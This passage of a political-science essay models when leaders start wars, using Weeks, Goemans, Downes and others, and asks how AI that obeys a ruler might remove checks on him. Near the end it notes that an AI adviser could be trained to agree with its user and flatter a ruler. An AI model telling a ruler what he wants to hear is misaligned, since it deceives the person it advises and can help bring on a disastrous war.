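In this example, a settlement is worth 0.40 to a leader, who loses 0.05 by fighting and 1 if he is removed from office, as much as he would gain by winning the prize. If his audience would remove him after a defeat with probability 0.6, he does better by fighting than by settling only if his chance of winning is above (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.6) / 1.6 = 0.66. For a personalist, with *r* at Weeks's 0.125, the threshold is (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.125) / 1.125 = 0.51. All the inputs are illustrative except Weeks's 0.125. The personalist would therefore prefer a war with a 60 per cent chance of success to the settlement, but the leader with a strong audience would not.

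A leader who judges the odds correctly and never starts a war with less than a 66 per cent chance of success should lose at most 34 per cent of the wars he starts in the long run. Machines and democracies lose less often than that. For personalists the limit is 49 per cent, and bosses and strongmen both lose more often. The strongmen's record matches a 27 per cent chance of victory, which would be worth taking only if the settlement on offer were worth no more than about 0.13. Impunity alone therefore probably does not explain the strongmen's defeats. Wars they did not choose, bad judgement and weak armies probably all contributed.

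The formula also depends on *K*, but only through the product *rK*, so an unlikely but terrible fate can deter a leader as much as a likely but mild one. The personalist's threshold rises to 0.66 if losing office is 4.8 times as bad for him as for the other leader, because 0.125 × 4.8 = 0.6.

A difference of that size is plausible. Goemans counted 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982. About 60 per cent left by regular means, and roughly a tenth of those were then exiled. Of the 38 per cent who left irregularly, for example in a coup, 76 per cent were exiled, imprisoned or killed. If personalist dictators mostly fall by force, losing office is much worse for them than for a party leader who can retire, as Khrushchev did.

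### Why an unpunished leader may still prefer peace

The settlement in the formula is fixed, but a real opponent can offer more to avoid a war. An opponent that thinks the odds are even and would also lose 0.05 by fighting will concede up to 0.55. If the leader agrees that the odds are even, the least he will accept is 0.15 when *r* is 0.6 and about 0.39 when *r* is 0.125, the personalist's value. Both leaders can reach a settlement, but the range of possible bargains is less than half as wide for the personalist.

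In her reply to Goemans, Weeks says that immunity to the costs of fighting or losing shrinks the bargaining range, which makes secrecy or mistrust more likely to cause talks to fail. In the example, the leader overestimates his chances while his opponent still thinks they are even. No bargain exists if a leader with a strong audience believes his chance of winning is above 75 per cent, but for a personalist the threshold is only 64 per cent.

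Jackson and Morelli's measure of political bias helps to show how far impunity alone can move a leader towards war. In the earlier example of two equal countries, a leader weighed an expected gain of 25 units against an expected loss of 35 and wanted war once his bias passed 1.4. A leader with a bias of 1 might value his office at 50 units, the same amount a winner takes. If he has an even chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of being removed if he loses, fear of removal adds 15 units to his expected loss. He then behaves like a leader with a bias of 35/50 = 0.7, who is much less willing to fight than his country's interests would justify. His effective bias rises to 0.92 if the chance of removal after defeat is 0.125, and to 1 if there is no such chance, which is still below 1.4.

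So a leader who no longer risks removal weighs war as the whole country would. To get past 1.4 he must also gain something from war that the country does not, or escape some of the country's losses. Lack of accountability can therefore explain why an unusually cautious leader becomes an average one, but a belligerent dictator must have other reasons to fight.

### When losing office is the greater fear

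Debs and Goemans (2010) offer a different explanation in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*. They trace the differences in how much types of dictator fight to how violently a regime replaces its leaders. Where force plays a larger role in replacing leaders, losing office is worse for the leader, and keeping it depends more on the outcome of international bargaining. In the formula, both *r* and *K* are higher.

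Without changes to the formula, this would make the rulers with the worst prospects the most cautious. With *r* at 0.6, increasing *K* from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 0.66 to 0.84. But Debs and Goemans argue the opposite, that leaders make more concessions when losing office is less punishing and when international outcomes affect their tenure less. In their theory, an outcome short of war can also threaten a leader's hold on office, because where violence decides who rules, a bargain that weakens him militarily can encourage his rivals.

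The formula can include this if *q* is the chance that he loses office after giving way. The settlement is then worth *s* − *qK*, and he does better by fighting if the chance of winning exceeds (*s* + *c* + *rK* − *qK*) / (1 + *rK*). With illustrative values of 0.6 for *r* and 0.4 for *q*, the threshold is 0.41 when *K* is 1 and 0.37 when *K* is 4. A harsher fate now makes the leader more willing to fight, as Debs and Goemans predict, because conceding is nearly as dangerous as losing. Saddam's refusal to leave Kuwait makes more sense if he feared that a humiliating retreat would bring on the coup his generals were talking about. Chiozza and Goemans make the related argument that leaders in danger at home may gamble on war.

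Debs and Goemans also explain the peacefulness of democracies differently. They argue that a war's outcome has relatively little effect on how long democratic leaders stay in office, and that former presidents usually live comfortably, so democratic leaders can compromise more easily. If this is why democracies are restrained, voters' power to punish a defeat, and the loss of that power, matter less than Weeks's theory implies.

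The two sides' findings about tenure conflict, perhaps partly because they count different leaders. Croco and Weeks fault earlier research for ignoring whether a leader was culpable and whether institutions made him vulnerable. Mixing leaders who chose a war with leaders who inherited one could understate how much a defeat threatens the democratic leaders who chose it. Croco and Weeks have the better-targeted test of which leaders lose office over wars they started. But their result concerns only *r*, so it doesn't refute the argument that leaders' choices are also driven by fear of what will happen to them after they leave office.

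### A leader guarded by obedient AI

AI that obeys the leader might be able to block attempts at removal. Suppose it cut the chance of losing office after a defeat to 0.02. With the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.02) / 1.02 = 0.46. The table compares this case with the earlier ones at different costs of removal and fighting. Every input is illustrative except the 0.125 for the personalist.

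| Leader | Chance of removal after defeat (*r*) | Threshold with *K* = 1, *c* = 0.05 | Threshold with *K* = 4.8, *c* = 0.05 | Threshold with *K* = 1, *c* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong domestic audience | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Personalist | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Guarded by obedient AI | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Obedient AI lowers the required chance of winning by 20 points for a general secretary or prime minister who starts in the top row, but by only 5 for a ruler who is already a personalist. Under this mechanism, the largest change would come in regimes that now have a working check on the leader. The record of past personalists would be a fair guide to the result, since they already had most of the impunity that AI could provide.

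The exception is a ruler who faces a terrible fate if he loses power. For this reason, past personalists may have been as cautious as accountable leaders, as the 4.8 column shows. AI that made losing power very unlikely would remove that caution too, lowering the threshold from 0.66 to 0.50.

Obedient AI would make a leader less willing to fight if rivals would otherwise overthrow him for conceding. In the example based on Debs and Goemans, such a leader had a threshold of 0.41 or less. Obedient AI would reduce his risk of removal after a humiliating settlement as well as after a defeat, so his threshold would rise towards 0.45. Whether AI that secures a ruler makes war more likely therefore depends on what he feared before he had it.

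A foreign army can remove a leader too. The 1991 coalition stopped short of Baghdad, but the American-led invasion of 2003 ended Saddam's rule. Obedient AI that could protect a leader from his colleagues could protect him from an invader only by helping to win the war. If defeat brought a 10 per cent chance of removal from abroad on top of the 2 per cent at home, the threshold would return to 0.51. A leader guarded by AI would therefore have more reason to avoid war with enemies able and willing to depose him than with weaker ones.

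AI could also reduce the losses of whoever starts a war. The Metasophist suggests that advanced AI would cost nothing to copy, and that leaders might expect a war begun in cyberspace to stay there and kill fewer people. In the formula, this lowers *c* and does not change *r*. AI bound by law or office could have this effect as easily as AI that obeys the leader, but it would still let a party or parliament dismiss him after a defeat.

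The last column of the table shows the effect of cutting the cost of fighting from 0.05 to 0.01. The threshold falls by less than 3 points for the leader with a strong audience and by about 4 points for the one guarded by AI. It falls less for the first leader because defeat could also lose him his job, so a smaller drop in his odds of winning cancels out the benefit of the lower cost.

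## Officers and elites who push leaders towards war

Officers and other elites who can remove a leader for losing a war can also remove him for refusing to fight one. They may restrain him or push him towards war, depending on what they want, and a leader they cannot remove is free from both pressures. By protecting leaders from removal, obedient AI could therefore make some of them more peaceful. This is most likely in juntas and civilian governments that do not control their armies, and only where the leader wants war less than his officers do.

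### What officers want

Weeks expects officers to favour force partly because their training teaches them to look for threats, to treat force as a normal tool of policy and to doubt that diplomacy will work. They also gain from war and arms build-ups, which bring the armed forces money and prestige.

This could explain why juntas start more disputes than machines in her main model, although both remove defeated leaders at about the same rate. In the earlier example, a leader with a strong audience needed a 66 per cent chance of winning before he preferred war to a settlement worth 0.40. If he and his fellow officers expect only 0.20 from diplomacy, he needs only a 53 per cent chance, even though they would punish a defeat just as readily.

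The evidence that officers are more hawkish than civilians is fairly weak. Weeks cites Richard Betts's study of the advice American officers gave in Cold War crises. By her count, the officers were more hawkish than the civilians in 21 per cent of cases, equally hawkish in 65 per cent and less hawkish in 14 per cent. When the two groups disagreed, officers were more hawkish about three times in five. These officers were advising civilians who could overrule them, and officers who govern a country may behave differently.

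Other scholars think soldiers are unusually cautious. Samuel Huntington argued in the 1950s that professional officers rarely favour war, because they expect the worst of an enemy and want to be stronger before they fight. An officer who exaggerates a threat may conclude that his country should strike first, but he may equally conclude that it isn't ready. Ludwig Beck, the chief of the German army's general staff, resigned in August 1938 because he thought an attack on Czechoslovakia would lead to a wider war that Germany would lose. Replacing officers like Beck with AI would remove a source of restraint.

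### Gambling to stay in office

An audience can push a leader towards war even if nobody in it wants one. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Goemans sets out an argument from his book with Giacomo Chiozza, *Leaders and International Conflict*. A leader who is already likely to lose office has little more to fear from a defeat, because his colleagues will probably remove him anyway, while a victory might keep him in power.

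Suppose a leader has a 70 per cent chance of losing office if he keeps the peace. Victory in a war would cut this to 10 per cent, and defeat would raise it to 95 per cent. If the odds of winning are even, going to war lowers his risk to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 95 = 52.5 per cent. War improves his chance of keeping office if his chance of winning is above about 29 per cent. A leader whose peacetime risk is only 5 per cent has almost nothing to gain at home from winning, so he would need about a 95 per cent chance of winning for war to help him, even if victory made him completely safe.

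*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models a leader who must keep the loyalty of some fraction of the selectorate, the people who have a say in who rules. Their response depends on how an international conflict turns out, and his need for their support gives him an appetite for risk that he might not have as a private person. In the model, he can gamble on war without having a reckless personality or being uncertain about the other side.

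Suppose a leader can accept a settlement worth 50 or fight a war that will bring him either 100 or nothing, with even odds. If his supporters will abandon him for anything less than 60, the settlement will certainly end his career, while the war gives him an even chance of staying in office. If they would accept 40, the settlement keeps him in office and the war would be foolish. Supporters can therefore push a leader into war or restrain him, depending on how much they demand.

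If obedient AI made a leader safe at home, the leader would no longer need to gamble on war to stay in power. But it would also remove the fear of being ousted, which deters secure leaders from starting wars they might lose.

### The Falklands in 1982

Weeks and Goemans disagree most directly about Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands. General Galtieri became president in December 1981 with the support of Admiral Jorge Anaya, the navy's commander and a fellow junta member. Goemans cites the political scientist David Pion-Berlin, who says Anaya backed the new government on condition that it break the deadlock with Britain over the islands. Under pressure from Anaya, the junta decided on 6 January 1982 to invade. A book by three Argentine journalists describes the same bargain and suggests that further delay would have ended it and split the regime.

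Goemans concludes that Galtieri invaded largely because he feared that Anaya would overthrow him. He adds that South American leaders who fell by force in those decades usually suffered exile, prison or death, so Galtieri had reason to fear the same. The more familiar explanation is that the junta wanted to distract a discontented public. But the January decision came almost three months before the mass protests in Buenos Aires on 30 March, which fits pressure from inside the junta somewhat better.

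Weeks agrees that Galtieri worried about what his fellow officers wanted, Anaya included, but disputes that he was making a desperate gamble. She points out that members of the junta supported a war over the islands before they came to power, so fear of each other did not create the preference. She also found that juntas in Argentina and in similar neighbouring regimes usually did not severely punish the leaders they deposed. Galtieri went to prison for the invasion, but only after democracy had returned.

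She is probably right about the punishment. Goemans's figures cover every South American leader who lost office, including civilian presidents whom the army overthrew, and an officer forced out by his colleagues is in a different position. The junta did not imprison Viola, Galtieri's predecessor, when it pushed him out. He went to prison after a civilian government put the former military rulers on trial. If Galtieri expected similar treatment from the junta, he had little to fear from losing office beyond disappointment.

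Weeks also tries to explain Anaya's eagerness for war, which Goemans takes as given. She attributes much of it to his naval background and the interests of his service. In her view, war was more likely because officers were making the decision. Civilians would have been more inclined to take the issue to the United Nations, where many members supported decolonisation, and less interested in the military advantages of moving first. She thinks they would also have paid more attention to British politics, whereas the junta judged British resolve by the forces near the islands.

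Weisiger doubts that military attitudes are needed to explain Argentina's invasion of the Falklands. In secret talks, British officials had said they would cede the islands if the islanders agreed, and had shown frustration that the islanders would not. To retake the islands, Britain would need to make amphibious landings thousands of miles from home, without a local base. The junta could reasonably hope that Britain would accept a bloodless seizure. Weisiger also asks why, if its officers were so inclined to use force, the same regime accepted a diplomatic process that went against it in its dispute with Chile over the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America.

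Weeks replied that she does not consider the junta irrational. When leaders know little about an opponent, they can find good reasons for many different decisions, and she claims only that civilians in the same position would have been less likely to choose war. That claim is hard to test with one case, and she does not explain the difference between the Falklands and the Beagle Channel.

If Galtieri had commanded forces that obeyed only him, Anaya could not have threatened him, and if Goemans is right, Galtieri might then have left the Falklands alone. On Weeks's account, he would still have been a general who doubted diplomacy and had long favoured an invasion. If Weisiger is right, anyone who wanted the islands would have thought them easy to take. The bargain with Anaya shows that Galtieri's colleagues pushed him towards war, and they also removed him for losing it. There is much less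 evidence that he would have kept the peace without them.

### Armies that civilian governments do not control

Weeks predicts that machines, dictatorships in which civilian elites can remove the leader, are cautious about war. This assumes that civilians control the army, and Downes argues that they often do not. He says the typology leaves out civilian governments whose leaders must also answer to the military, and he expects these to be more warlike than ordinary machines. Officers may remove a leader who resists their plans, or they may start the fighting themselves.

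Japan in 1931 is his clearest example. The Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed in Manchuria, provoked a war there against the direct orders of the prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijiro. Wakatsuki announced that the army would avoid aggravating the conflict, but field commanders repeatedly ignored orders from Tokyo. The War Ministry and the General Staff supported them, and the government could not stop their advance. Officers later escalated border fighting with the Soviet Union in the same way.

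Japanese officers could also bring down a government legally. Under the constitution of 1889, the armed services answered only to the emperor. A cabinet needed an army minister and a navy minister, so either service could topple it by withdrawing its minister or refusing to name one. Downes cites the historian Saburo Ienaga, who documents several times the military used this power, including in 1912, 1937 and 1940. A prime minister who opposed a war might therefore lose office without a coup.

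Weeks codes Japan as a machine in 1931 and as a junta by 1937. Downes objects that the regime's structure did not change between those years. The prime minister in 1937, Konoe Fumimaro, was a civilian, and there had been no coup. Weeks replies that she classifies a regime by who can punish the leader, whatever the leader's profession. Naval officers had assassinated a prime minister in 1932, and in 1936 about 1,400 soldiers had joined a rebellion that killed several leading politicians. By 1937, she argues, civilian leaders knew that their survival depended on the military.

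Weeks replied by classifying such regimes as juntas, which is reasonable but does not fully answer Downes's criticism. A junta's leader takes his officers into account when he decides on war, but Wakatsuki did not make the decision at all. Weeks acknowledged that she had not considered whether juntas led by civilians behave differently from those led by officers, and that competition between civilians and officers might lead to even worse judgements about an enemy.

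Downes also discusses Germany before 1914, where the army planned its campaigns with almost no civilian involvement. Its Schlieffen Plan, for a war against France, required German troops to march through neutral Belgium, which made it likely that Britain would join the war. The civilian government wanted to keep Britain out, but Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow held that if the chief of staff thought the march necessary, diplomacy had to adjust to it. The army undid the government's policy without any officer disobeying an order, because the civilians had left the choice to the army.

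In Egypt in 1967, the struggle was between two officers, President Nasser and his military chief, Amer. In Risa Brooks's account, on which Downes relies, Amer blocked Nasser's attempts to control officer appointments. Amer also ran the intelligence agencies, which spied so much on Nasser and his allies that they collected little information about Israel's army. The military misled Nasser about how ready it was to fight.

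After Amer sent troops into the Sinai on his own initiative, Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which Israel regarded as grounds for war. It is unclear who was ultimately responsible for the closure. If Brooks is right, Nasser might have avoided a war Egypt was unprepared for with better control of his own forces. But he announced the closure himself, in a defiant speech to air force officers, so he was at least willing to risk war.

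It is uncertain how common such regimes are. Downes uses Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, in which 501 leaders lost office irregularly, usually by force. Military actors overthrew 260 of them, or 52 per cent. Juntas account for only about 14 per cent of the years of authoritarian rule in Weeks's data, so Downes infers that many coups must happen under other regimes. Many civilian leaders therefore have reason to fear their armies, but the figures don't show how many of those armies wanted a war abroad, and most coups have had domestic causes.

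### When a leader would be more peaceful without his officers

Obedient AI could ease this pressure in juntas, in civilian governments with independent armies, and for rulers like Nasser who only appear to control their forces. It could also do so in some elected governments. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir, near Kargil, and fought India for more than two months. The prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said that his generals had not properly informed him of the plan, but the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, denied this. The effect would be small in a party regime that firmly controls its army, as the Soviet Union did, because its leader faces little such pressure.

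The AI would also have to obey the leader rather than his officers. AI units that obeyed Wakatsuki would have halted in 1931 when he told them to. If they had obeyed the commanders in Manchuria instead, those commanders could have ignored Tokyo without needing even their own soldiers' cooperation.

AI bound by law or office could also prevent a mutiny, provided that the law puts the army under the government. Japan's constitution did not, so AI that followed it would not have had to obey Wakatsuki. Where the law gives civilians command, as in most democracies, this kind of AI would stop generals from starting wars on their own and still leave parliament free to dismiss the prime minister. A country therefore doesn't need AI loyal to one person to solve the problem Japan had in Manchuria.

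Fear of removal is harder to deal with, because officers or ministers may have a lawful right to dismiss a leader who makes peace. The removal formula shows when escaping that fear would make him more peaceful. With a settlement worth 0.40 and a cost of fighting of 0.05, a leader whom nobody can remove prefers war once his chance of winning passes 45 per cent. At exactly those odds, he would lose the war 55 per cent of the time. If his colleagues would remove him after a defeat with probability *r*, going to war carries a risk of 0.55 × *r* to his job. If they would remove him for settling with probability *q*, they push him towards war when

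*q* > 0.55*r*.

When *q* is lower than this, they restrain him. If a leader has a 0.6 chance of removal after defeat, *q* would have to be above 0.33 for his colleagues to push him towards war, which means they would need to be more than half as likely to remove him for making peace as for losing a war. This threshold is the same however bad it is to lose office, as long as it is equally bad after peace and after defeat. A harsher fate makes the pressure stronger but doesn't change its direction.

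The leader's own views also matter. If nobody could remove him, an officer who thinks a settlement is worth only 0.20 would fight whenever his chance of winning was above 25 per cent. Freeing him from his colleagues would make him more peaceful only if they had been at least 45 per cent likely to remove him for settling. Galtieri may have been such a leader, if Weeks is right about what he wanted before he took power.

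It is unclear whether strongmen, military rulers who have escaped the control of their fellow officers, start more disputes than juntas, because Weeks's pooled and fixed-effects estimates disagree.

The effect on the world as a whole also depends on how many regimes of each type there are. Weisiger counts 294 country-years of juntas in Weeks's data and 627 of machines. Suppose obedient AI made every junta as peaceful as a democracy, which is generous, and every machine as belligerent as a boss. On Weeks's pooled estimates, the machines would start about four additional disputes for every one that the juntas avoided. The ratio would be lower if many of her machines had armies like Japan's. But few of them probably did, because Downes expects regimes with such armies to be unusually aggressive, and Weeks's machines start fewer disputes than democracies. More such regimes may be among the new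 or unstable ones outside her four types, where coups are common.

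## The kind of person who becomes an unchecked leader

When colleagues can't constrain a leader, his own wishes carry more weight, so the effect of removing that constraint depends on who he is. Saddam Hussein took part in an attempt to assassinate Iraq's prime minister in 1959, when he was 22. Twenty years later he carried out a purge of the party leadership that ended in executions. A rival would probably have removed a gentler politician before he gained Saddam's power.

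Weeks gives this kind of selection as a second explanation for why personalist leaders are belligerent. The more of the bosses' record it explains, the more that record overstates what obedient AI would lead a cautious chancellor to do.

### Rebels and revolutionaries

Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, compared the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. The leaders most likely to start disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat.

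Horowitz, Stam and Cali Ellis, who co-wrote a book on leaders' backgrounds, explain why in a post on the Cambridge Blog. Soldiers who never fought are familiar with force but have not faced death in battle. Rebellions and coups fail much more often than they succeed, so they may attract people who are willing to take big risks, and those who reach power that way have learned that taking such risks works.

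In the University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores 'Why Leaders Fight'*, Horowitz gives Kaiser Wilhelm II and Saddam as examples of leaders with a military background but no combat experience. Saddam doesn't fit this group well, because he never served as a regular soldier and became a general as a politician. His part in the 1959 plot makes him a clearer example of a leader who had been a rebel.

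People who seek power may also be more willing to fight over other things. *Implicit motives and conflict intensity* (2026), a meta-analysis of 24 studies, covers research comparing the language of documents from intense and mild conflicts. It treats the link between a desire for power and more intense conflict as well supported. But the documents come from the conflicts themselves, so their language may reflect the crisis more than the leader's character.

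Revolutions bring many former rebels to power, and countries are unusually likely to fight other states after a revolution. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, point out that revolutions frequently end in personalist dictatorship. They found that these revolutions were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that produced other forms of government.

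Comparing the two groups of revolutions is better than counting which regimes started the conflicts that followed, because the count doesn't account for how long each kind of regime was in power. For example, if personalist regimes had started 70 per cent of the conflicts and accounted for half the years of revolutionary rule, they would have started conflicts at about 2.3 times the rate of other revolutionary regimes. If they had accounted for 60 per cent of the years, the ratio would be about 1.6, and at 70 per cent the rates would be equal.

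That comparison deals with part of the selection problem, because every regime in it came out of a revolution. Part of the problem remains, because the revolutionary who ends up ruling alone is often the one who was readiest to destroy his comrades, as Stalin did. Colgan and Weeks argue that personalist rule empowers and entrenches leaders who already want to change the international order and are willing to take large risks. They do not claim that the lack of checks creates aggression from nothing.

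### When a check makes a difference

The threat of removal makes little difference to a leader who doesn't want to fight. Suppose cautious leaders start a dispute in 2 per cent of years, whether or not anyone can remove them, while belligerent leaders start one in 4 per cent of years if colleagues can remove them and in 10 per cent if nobody can. Suppose also that one in five party leaders is belligerent, compared with three in five personalist rulers. The table gives the average yearly risk of a dispute for each group, with and without the threat of removal.

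| | One leader in five is belligerent | Three leaders in five are belligerent |
|---|---|---|
| **Colleagues can remove the leader** | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| **Nobody can remove the leader** | 3.6% | 6.8% |

All the inputs are invented, but the risk rises from 2.4 per cent in the top left to 6.8 per cent in the bottom right, which is close to the threefold difference between machines and bosses in Weeks's pooled model. If AI removed the check and the same kind of people went on leading party regimes, the risk would rise by half, to 3.6 per cent. More than half of the gap between 2.4 and 6.8 per cent exists only because belligerent leaders and missing checks occur together.

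Other inputs would divide the gap differently, so researchers need data on the leaders themselves. They also need a measure of belligerence that isn't based on the wars a leader started, or the test would be circular. Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders' Willingness to Use Force*, provide such a measure for all national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They treat hawkishness as a hidden trait and infer it from a leader's experiences, political orientation and psychological traits.

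*Checks and Balances*, a chapter of an online teaching text, combines this measure with Weeks's regime types for 1945 to 1999 to estimate how much a leader's hawkishness changes the probability that his country starts a militarized dispute in a given year. Hawkishness made little or no difference in democracies, juntas and strongman regimes. Under bosses and machines, hawkish leaders were clearly more likely than dovish ones to start a dispute.

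The results for democracies and bosses fit the idea that a check matters most when the leader wants war. The result for machines doesn't fit, because leaders in those regimes are supposed to answer to party colleagues who can remove them. If those colleagues fail to restrain a hawk, AI that freed a general secretary from them would change his foreign policy less than Weeks's theory implies.

The chapter interprets the flat result for strongmen as a sign that military regimes restrain their leaders fairly well. That is doubtful, because strongmen were among the most frequent initiators in the same data. They also tended to score high on hawkishness, so the data probably included too few dovish strongmen for a good comparison.

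Bosses' hawkishness varied widely but tended towards the lower end of the scale, yet they and the strongmen were the most likely to start disputes. So the backgrounds and beliefs that Carter and Smith measure do not explain the bosses' record well. The lack of a check on bosses' power may matter more than the kind of person who becomes a boss. Or the measure may miss whatever ruthlessness brings a civilian to sole power, since a party official can be ruthless without having been a soldier or a rebel.

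The chapter is a teaching exercise, and it notes that a fuller model might give different results. Its model accounts for how long a country has been at peace but not for its neighbours, rivals or military strength, so hawkish party leaders may simply have governed countries with more enemies. The companion chapter, *Unchecked Interests*, uses the same measure of hawkishness but replaces Weeks's types with a scale of democracy. In that analysis, more democratic countries were better at restraining leaders who favoured force.

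### Presidents who no longer face voters

A president in his final term was elected in the ordinary way, but voters can no longer punish him at the next election. If he becomes more aggressive, a violent rise to power like Saddam's cannot be the reason.

Researchers disagree about whether this happens. In *War and the Reelection Motive*, Zeigler et al. (2013) studied 48 democracies with term limits and found that leaders in their final terms were more likely to start conflicts than those who could run again. Recessions also made conflict more likely, but only when the leader could still seek re-election. Leaders who couldn't run again seemed to lose both a restraint on starting conflicts and a motive to use them to distract the public from a recession.

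In *Term Limits, Leader Preferences, and Interstate Conflict*, Carter and Nordstrom (2017) used a new measure of term limits and found the opposite on average. Leaders legally barred from another term were less likely to start conflicts than those who still had to face voters. The difference appeared among dovish leaders but not among hawkish ones. They relate this to theories of how states anticipate each other's incentives to fight. A simpler reading is that a dove who no longer needs votes can avoid conflicts the public would have supported.

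The two studies may disagree partly because they measure term limits differently. Carter and Nordstrom's result is more informative for AI because it separates leaders by what they want. It suggests that an elected dove might become more peaceful once he no longer needed votes. But a final-term president is far from unchecked. Legislators can refuse him money and generals can refuse his orders. He also knows he will soon leave office, whereas a leader with obedient AI might not have to.

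### Whether power changes the person who holds it

If power itself makes people reckless, who becomes leader matters less, because even a careful prime minister would grow more dangerous after acquiring obedient AI. Psychologists have studied this question mostly with volunteers. Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined results from 813 independent samples with 269,534 participants. Power was associated with more attention to rewards and less inhibited behaviour, and more weakly with less attention to threats.

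Sabey says in *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that people who feel powerful are more inclined to take risks, and that power strengthens tendencies people already have, including helpful ones. If this applies to rulers, the choice of leader matters more, since power would make a belligerent person bolder and a conciliatory one more active in seeking agreements.

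In much of this research, however, participants never get any power. The most common method is priming, in which participants remember or imagine having power over others. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, cite a review of 399 experiments in which 54 per cent of the manipulations used priming. Participants may guess what the researcher expects of a powerful person and behave accordingly.

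Khademi and colleagues tested this concern online with 1,632 people. They primed some participants and gave others real control over resources, letting one member of each group decide how to divide lottery tickets among five others while an observer had no say. Priming made participants much more likely to guess the purpose of the study. Power slightly increased the risks people said they would take, but it had no significant effect on either measure in which their choices had real consequences.

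Dividing lottery tickets is very different from governing Iraq, so the experiment cannot show that decades of absolute rule leave a person unchanged. It does show that the laboratory evidence that power changes people is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

How secure a person's power is may matter more than how much of it he has. In Social Science Space (2012), Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky describe three studies in which people with unstable power took more risks than people with secure power, whether in deciding their organisation's future, playing blackjack or using their own money. This agrees with Chiozza and Goemans's argument that insecure leaders are the ones who gamble on war, though the participants weren't risking their lives or control of a country.

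### Three ways a leader could come to have obedient AI

The record of dictatorships is a poor guide to how a leader chosen in the ordinary way by voters or a party would behave after acquiring obedient AI. Pooled comparisons between bosses and democracies partly reflect the kind of person who becomes a boss, and that selection would not apply to such a leader. Wright's estimate of change within the same pairs of states is a closer guide, though it is smaller and less certain. A hawkish incumbent would probably start more conflicts than before, while a dovish one might start the same number or fewer.

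The record could fit this kind of leader more closely for two reasons. First, if incumbents can choose between AI that obeys them personally and AI bound by law or office, those who choose personal obedience may not be typical. A prime minister who insists on it is already showing some of the ambition expected from selection. Second, once the office came with unchecked power, it would attract more ruthless people and give them more reason to break the rules to win it. In the table's example, the risk would rise from 3.6 per cent under the incumbent towards 6.8 per cent under successors.

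The record applies most directly to a person who takes power using AI, because a coup would still require ambition and disregard for others. Even this comparison is imperfect. Past rebels usually failed, so the winners were unusually willing to take risks. If AI made a seizure of power likely to succeed, more cautious people might attempt one, and success would not teach them to take big risks. However, past usurpers had to win over armed followers, who may have rejected some candidates as too cruel or unstable, while an obedient AI would accept any of them. No past case shows which effect would be larger.

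If AI keeps a ruler in office for decades, the most relevant evidence is about how a leader's age affects conflict. Horowitz and Stam analysed more than 100,000 observations of pairs of states between 1875 and 2002 in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*. Older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes. The pattern reversed in personalist regimes, where the risk of conflict relative to other regimes fell as the ruler aged.

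Kim Il Sung fits this pattern. He invaded South Korea in 1950, at 38, and ruled North Korea until 1994 without starting another full-scale war. Vladimir Putin is an exception, since he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, at 69, after leading Russia for more than two decades. The data end twenty years before that invasion, so they don't cover it.

The older dictators in the data are also survivors. Idi Amin sent troops into Tanzania in 1978 and lost Uganda the next year, so the data include no decisions he made as an elderly ruler. Old dictators may seem cautious partly because reckless ones lost power when they were younger. AI might not have saved Amin from the Tanzanian army, but it could keep in office reckless rulers whom their own officers would have overthrown. Old dictators could then be more dangerous than those of the past.

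## Advisers who do not contradict the leader

A cautious leader can start a disastrous war if he believes it will be short and successful. Dictators are prone to this mistake because the people around them have reasons to hide bad news. AI has no career, family or life to lose, so it might tell a ruler the bad news his generals would hide. But developers can train a model to agree with its user, deliberately or by accident, and false or missing information can make its advice wrong.

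### From the field report to the decision

Suppose a ruler asks whether his army could seize a neighbour's province. A battalion commander with a third of his vehicles out of order reports that nearly all work, because the last commander who admitted to a shortage lost his post. Staff officers combine reports from dozens of battalions and leave out the few that mention problems. An intelligence officer exaggerates how many people across the border would welcome an invasion, since he has spent years and a large budget recruiting supporters there. The head of his agency picks the most encouraging findings for a one-page summary. When the ruler asks his ministers for their views, one has doubts but keeps quiet because he sees the others nodding.

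Nobody in this chain has told a very big lie, and few know what the others changed. The ruler hears the same answer from the army, the spies and the cabinet, but they agree because they are all afraid of him, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources. He may suspect that they flatter him, but he can't tell which reports are inflated or by how much.

A leader who overestimates his chances of winning a war demands more in negotiations. In the earlier $100 example, with even odds and a cost of $20 to each side, a well-informed leader accepts any share above $30 and his opponent concedes up to $70. Suppose the staff, the agencies and the ministers each add 15 points to the chance of victory, so that an honest estimate of 50 per cent reaches the leader as 95 per cent. War then seems worth $95 − $20 = $75 to him, which is more than the $70 his opponent will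 concede. If only two of the three groups had exaggerated, he would have heard 80 per cent and accepted anything above $60, so a deal would still have been possible. The bargaining range shrinks by the size of the overestimate, and it vanishes once the overestimate exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting. A leader who does not fear removal starts with a narrower range, so a smaller overestimate is enough to eliminate it.

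### Why dictators appoint weak advisers

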